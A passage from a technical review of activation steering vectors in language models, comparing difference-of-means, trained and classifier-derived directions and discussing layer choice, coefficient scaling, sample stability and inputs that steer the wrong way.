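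The comparison also doesn't test a simple improvement to DiffMean, a better-matched baseline. To train on preferences, Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer the same instructions without the concept. These responses would suit a difference of means much better than the original baseline, because they share the author, genre and instructions of the target texts. Subtracting their average would cancel most of the unwanted differences in DiffMean. All the reported DiffMean scores use the original baseline, so the gap of almost three to one may reflect both the benefit of training and the poorly matched texts.

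### The cost to other abilities

AxBench measures whether a response relates to an instruction, but not whether it is correct. Bao and colleagues therefore also measured how often the models solved school arithmetic problems while steered towards a concept, averaged over 50 concepts.

| Percentage of problems solved | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
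| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Trained vector, every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Both vectors in the table were learned from preferences. Adding one at every token left the models almost unable to solve the problems, although vectors of this type scored well on AxBench. Adding it at four tokens did much less damage, but still more than a prompt did. Nobody has reported the same test for a difference of means, which AxBench also adds at every token. A vector that steers more weakly might do less harm, but we can't tell from its AxBench score whether it does.

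When Bao and colleagues added a request to avoid the concept, the steering prompt was the easiest method to override, and the trained vectors resisted the request better. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports a similar advantage for vectors when they are used to suppress a concept and an attacker tries to bring it back through the prompt. Vectors may therefore be preferable when users have a reason to undo the steering, even if a prompt gives better text for cooperative users.

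### A translation test that favours classifiers

The difference of means does not always rank first in free text. Beaglehole and colleagues compared several kinds of steering vector for making Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B translate programs from Python to JavaScript. They prompted the models to restate the Python program, so only the vector steered them towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5.

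Directions from linear regression, logistic regression and the researchers' own Recursive Feature Machine all scored higher than the difference of means, and the Recursive Feature Machine scored highest. PCA produced no valid translations. To check the judge's ratings, the researchers ran 15 programs that had received the top rating. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the last did so after they removed an extra brace. When they repeated the comparison with translations into Mandarin, German and Spanish, all the methods succeeded and received similar ratings.

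These comparisons are fair in that the recipes shared the prompts, models and judge. But they use different data and a different judge from AxBench, and cover a much narrower set of targets. Two differences in method could also help the classifiers. Beaglehole and colleagues steered many layers at once, and they recorded activations just before the model continued a translation, whereas the AxBench classifier learns from every token of a finished response, including many that have little to do with the concept.

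The conflict between the two studies suggests that where researchers record activations can change which method works better. Separating this effect from the choice of target would require testing both kinds of training text with the same model and judge. The work has since appeared in *Science*, as MIT News reported, but the results here come from the first version.

### Three names for one direction in image models

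The latest benchmark with many of the same recipes avoids language-model judges by testing image models. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, use each vector to remove a concept from the final representation of an image, such as a background that misleads a classifier of birds. For a vector v of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Deleting everything along the vector's direction needs no coefficient and gives the same result for v and −v. Zaigrajew and colleagues then measure collateral damage, the change in performance on images that did not contain the concept.

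A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets by the widest possible gap, gave the best separation. It still caused unintended damage, often more than directions from sparse autoencoders did. As in AxBench, how well a method detects a concept was a poor guide to how well it intervenes on that concept. However, the ranking can't be applied to steering free text, because removing a concept from an image differs too much from adding one to text.

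Three methods in the benchmark produce the same vector, up to its length. DiffMean subtracts the mean of the images without the concept from the mean of those with it. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the images instead. Because all the images include those with the concept, FastCAV's vector is shorter but has the same direction.

The third, PatCAV, divides the covariance between the activations and the labels by the variance of the labels. With labels of 0 and 1 and a share p of images that have the concept,

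covariance = p(1 − p) × DiffMean

variance = p(1 − p)

so PatCAV equals DiffMean exactly. Once Zaigrajew and colleagues scale the three vectors to length 1, they are identical, provided they come from the same images. Any difference between their scores would have to come from the samples or from numerical error, and three similar scores count as one piece of evidence for the difference of means.

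## How much do layer, scale and training examples change the result?

The layer and steering strength can matter as much as what a researcher subtracts. In GPT-J, the gap between the raw average's scores at layers 9 and 15 is larger than the gain from centring, though the two scores come from separate studies. More training examples help only up to a point. About 150 pairs gave a stable contrastive vector for most of the 36 behaviours tested in Llama 2 7B Chat, but even vectors from 250 pairs steered about a third of inputs in the wrong direction.

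### Accuracy by layer

Jorgensen and colleagues compared raw and centred function vectors at every layer of GPT-J. Centring raised the average accuracy over six tasks for most of the 28 layers, sometimes by a lot. The main gain they report comes from layer 15, just past the middle.

Anisotropy did not predict which layers benefited from centring. The offset may matter only at layers where a task vector can work. If the model has not yet inferred the task, or too few layers remain to carry it out, both vectors will fail whatever the size of the offset. Another possible reason is that Jorgensen and colleagues measured anisotropy on ordinary text, while function vectors come from activations at the colon that ends a prompt. Those activations may share a component that the mean of ordinary text does not contain.

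Im and Li tested difference-of-means steering at different layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. The probability of the target answer rose with the steering layer until around layer 13 of 32, then declined. This supports starting a search for the best layer in the middle of a model, but the test covers only one steering method, one model and multiple-choice questions. Jorgensen and colleagues successfully steered stories well outside the middle, at layer 3 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 25 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

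A steering vector works best near the layer it came from. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Panickssery and colleagues found that applying a vector far from that layer sharply reduced its effect.

### Where to record activations within a layer

Im and Li also compared four sites within each layer:

1. the output of attention, before the model adds it to the residual stream
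2. the residual stream after this addition
3. the output of the feed-forward network, before the model adds it to the residual stream
4. the residual stream after this second addition

The fourth site tended to work best. Simple arithmetic suggests why. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the four difference-of-means vectors satisfy

v₂ = v₄ from the previous layer + v₁

v₄ = v₂ + v₃

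The vector from the fourth site combines what every attention and feed-forward module up to that layer contributes to the difference between target and baseline texts, while the vectors from the first and third sites each contain one module's contribution.

In a model like Llama 2, adding a vector to the output of attention has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream immediately afterwards. So if researchers inject each vector where they recorded it, any difference in results between these two sites must come from the vectors themselves.

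### Why coefficients from different studies are not comparable

Jorgensen and colleagues used very different coefficients even within their own paper.

| Vector | Model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Centred loving vector | GPT-2 Small | 65 |
| Centred non-toxic vector | GPT-2 Small | 80 |
| Activation addition, "Love" minus "Hate" | GPT-2 Small | 5 |
| Centred genre vectors | GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 60 |
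| Centred fantasy vector | Llama 2 7B, layer 25 | 3 |

The first three coefficients come from the same toxicity test. A coefficient's effect depends on the vector's length and direction, the length of the activations and the number of tokens that receive the vector, so the loving vector did not necessarily push the model 13 times as hard as activation addition.

A common unit for strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

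relative strength = α|v| / |h|

The paper gives no vector or activation lengths, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose activations have a length of 200 and each contains random noise of length 20. Suppose also that the true difference between loving and ordinary text has a length of 3, whether the vector comes from a single pair or from an average over 500 texts. The single-pair vector contains noise from two activations, so its length is about √(3² + 2 × 20²) = 28.4. Averaging over 500 texts reduces the noise, giving a length of about √(3² + 20²/500) = 3.13 if the baseline mean is precise.

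| | Single pair | Average of 500 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 5 | 65 |
| Vector length | 28.4 | 3.13 |
| Added length | 142 | 203 |
| Relative strength | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Added length along the true difference | 15 | 195 |

The coefficients differ by a factor of 13, but the relative strengths by a factor of only 1.4. Direction needs a separate measurement, as the last row shows, because most of the single-pair vector is noise. It disturbs the activation almost as much as the other vectors do while adding far less of the target property.

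The coefficient of 3 in Llama 2 7B could also be a strong push. For example, if the vector had length 12 and the activations had length 60, the relative strength would be 3 × 12 / 60 = 0.6.

Activation length also varies between layers of the same model. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, found that activations in Qwen2.5-7B grew quickly in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and grew sharply again near the output. An added vector of length 20 is half as long as an activation of length 40, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 400. A researcher who tests the same coefficient at every layer therefore changes the vector's strength relative to the activation as well as the layer.

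Jorgensen and colleagues do not mention rescaling their vectors. If they kept the original length, a coefficient of 65 would add 65 times the difference between the average activations for loving text and for training text. Such a large addition may help explain the repetitive declarations of love in their samples.

The number of steered tokens also matters. Jorgensen and colleagues add the vector at the final token, which could mean one token per prompt or, if the vector is added to each new token as it becomes the final one, all 80 tokens of a story continuation. Bao and colleagues' trained vectors harmed arithmetic much less when added at four prompt tokens than at every token. Relative strength does not reflect which tokens are steered, so studies need to report the positions separately.

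### What happens as the coefficient grows

At a low coefficient, the rest of the activation outweighs the steering vector and the output barely changes. A higher coefficient makes the target property more noticeable. Beyond some point, the vector outweighs the prompt's influence, and the model repeats itself or stops answering the request. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, the next-token scores depend only on the vector.

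*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured this pattern in Qwen3.5-27B. The share of coherent responses with the steered behaviour rose at lower steering strengths, then fell at higher ones as the output degenerated.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adopts a steerability score from earlier work, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average effects at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope is a reasonable summary if the effect keeps growing over this range, but it can't show where the effect peaks or when the text becomes unreadable.

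Comparing two vectors at the same strength can also rank them wrongly. Suppose two vectors produce the following results, where effect is the percentage of responses with the target property and fluency is scored out of 2.

| Relative strength | Vector A: effect | Vector A: fluency | Vector B: effect | Vector B: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 1.9 | 20% | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 1.6 | 40% | 1.8 |
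| 0.6 | 65% | 1.1 | 55% | 1.6 |

If the text must have a fluency of at least 1.6, vector B is the better choice because its largest effect is 55%, compared with 50% for vector A. Vector A has the larger effect at every strength, but vector B can be applied at a higher strength before fluency falls below 1.6.

### A fair test of steering vectors

A comparison of recipes should therefore separate the quality of a direction from the strength of the push. The following procedure would do this:

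1. Compute every vector from the same target texts, at the same sites and token positions. Recipes that need a baseline can use different baseline texts, but the study should report how many.
2. Scale every vector to length 1 and express its strength relative to the typical activation length at the steered layer.
3. Divide the test prompts into a validation set and a final test set. For each recipe, search over layers and strengths on the validation set only.
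4. Measure the target property, fluency and performance on an unrelated task at every setting.
5. Choose the setting with the largest effect for each recipe among those that reach the same minimum fluency.
6. Run the chosen settings once on the final test set, together with the unsteered model, random vectors of the same length and a written instruction.
7. Report the share of inputs that move the wrong way, and report results separately for inputs that already show the target property.

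Scaling the PCA and classifier directions to length 1 does not put them at a disadvantage, because the search over strengths rescales them as needed. The search should cover a wide range, and if the best strength is the highest one tested, the researchers should extend the range before comparing recipes.

The two main comparisons meet only some of these conditions. Im and Li did not measure fluency and gave the recipes unequal reach. AxBench comes closer, but it fixes the layer for each comparison, and its combined score can hide differences in how the vectors balance expressing the concept against staying fluent.

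### How many examples make a stable vector?

A steering vector is stable if another sample of the same kind of data would give nearly the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this for contrastive vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. For each behaviour, the paper computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations at layer 13, then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 subsets drawn at each size.

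On most of the datasets, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The behaviours that were easiest to steer generally needed fewer pairs.

The reason lies in how much the paired differences disagree. Let R be the typical length of a single paired difference divided by the length of the average difference. If all the differences point the same way, R is 1. If they point in various directions, they partly cancel and R is larger. For independent pairs with differences of similar length, the cosine between a vector from n pairs and the vector from unlimited data is approximately

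1 / √(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

In the thesis, R was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable ones. The formula then gives these values:

| Number of pairs | R = 2 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The measured similarities are slightly too high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Under the same assumptions, if a dataset's 150-pair vector just reaches a cosine of 0.95 with the reference, its cosine with the vector from unlimited data would be about 0.93. Vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.86 with each other.

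*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the shorter study that the thesis extends, also reports that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely. With 200 to 500 pairs, the cosine similarity between vectors from different samples exceeded 0.99. This is higher than expected from the formula for inconsistent behaviours, perhaps because such large samples shared many pairs.

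These numbers do not apply directly to mean-centred vectors. Fantasy stories and general web texts do not form matched pairs, so their characters, settings and topics add noise until averaging reduces it. A mean-centred vector will probably need more texts to be equally stable. If the texts are too narrow a collection, the vector can be stable but represent the wrong property.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

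A stable vector with a good average effect can still fail on many inputs. According to the thesis, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. Part of the variation came from the models' preference for particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes", even when the training data was balanced. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models.

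Braun and colleagues studied the problem on the same 36 datasets. They computed each contrastive vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1 and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the model's preference for the target answer:

effect = (target score − other score) with steering − (target score − other score) without steering

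The scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. A negative effect means steering made the target answer less likely relative to the alternative.

The steering effect was negative on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. At 50%, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction as often as in the right one. A negative effect does not always change the chosen answer, because a strong preference can weaken without reversing.

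Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training texts, using different combinations of an answer at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five examples of the behaviour or its opposite. The thesis gives the share of questions that moved the wrong way with each type of vector.

| Datasets | Range across the seven types of training text |
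|---|---|
| Six easiest to steer | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | 29% to 43% |
| Six hardest to steer | Around 50% |

All seven types had a positive average effect over the 36 datasets, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour often differed greatly, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The test questions always used the original format, which might favour vectors from training texts in that format.

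### Two measures that predict reliable steering

Two measures of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each paired difference and the steering vector. If the differences have similar lengths, agreement is approximately 1/R, so the reported values of R correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

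The second measure is the separation between target and baseline activations along the steering vector:

d′ = distance between the two means / typical standard deviation within a set

A d′ of 2 means that the averages of the two sets are two standard deviations apart. The sets formed separate clusters along the vector for behaviours that were easy to steer, but overlapped for difficult ones.

Directional agreement and the separation measure both correlated with a larger average effect and a smaller share of inputs that moved the wrong way. A researcher can calculate both from the training activations alone, before generating any text. Directional agreement depends on how the activations are paired, but the vector and the separation measure do not.

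Directional agreement predicted how reliably vectors steered when researchers compared behaviours using the same kind of training text, but it was less informative when they changed the text. Adding instructions or examples made the differences agree more, and some vectors reached a cosine of 0.95 with their reference after only ten pairs. Yet these vectors did not steer more reliably, probably because every pair now contained the same contrast between two instructions. That contrast could produce consistent differences that had little to do with how the model normally represents the behaviour.

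Anisotropy makes raw averages misleading in a similar way. The activations (10, 2) and (10, −2) each have a cosine of 0.98 with their average, (10, 0), because they share a large offset. Subtracting the offset leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions. High agreement is therefore evidence of a consistent behaviour only if subtracting the baseline removes what all the texts share.

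The evidence for both measures is a correlation across 36 multiple-choice datasets in one model. The experiments used layer 13 for every behaviour, so some of the difficult behaviours might have a more consistent direction at another layer.

### Why a different baseline cannot repair an inconsistent behaviour

Subtracting a baseline can remove the offset, a shared topic or a writing style from a steering vector. But the result is still one fixed vector that moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, so it fails when different inputs need different changes.

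Suppose that half the inputs need a change of u = (2, 0) and the other half need −u = (−2, 0). For any steering vector v,

v · (−u) = −(v · u)

If v moves the first half in the right direction, it must move the second half in the wrong direction, and if v is perpendicular to u, it helps neither half. This is true whether v is computed by subtracting the dataset mean, subtracting a set of opposite examples, or subtracting nothing.

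Real behaviours are rarely so evenly divided. More generally, suppose each input needs its own change uᵢ, and ū is the average of these changes. The average squared error of a fixed vector v then splits into the same two terms as in Im and Li's theorem:

average of |uᵢ − ū|² + |ū − v|²

A better baseline can bring v closer to ū, which reduces the second term. More examples can do the same by reducing noise. Neither affects the first term, which measures how much the required change varies across inputs.

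Irrelevant noise can make the paired differences disagree even when every input needs the same change, so low directional agreement does not prove that a behaviour is inconsistent. If noise is the cause, more data or a cleaner baseline should help. If the vector is already stable and many inputs still move the wrong way, the behaviour is more likely to be inconsistent, at least at that layer. One could then divide the inputs into more uniform groups and compute a vector for each, or use a method that adapts the change to the current activation.
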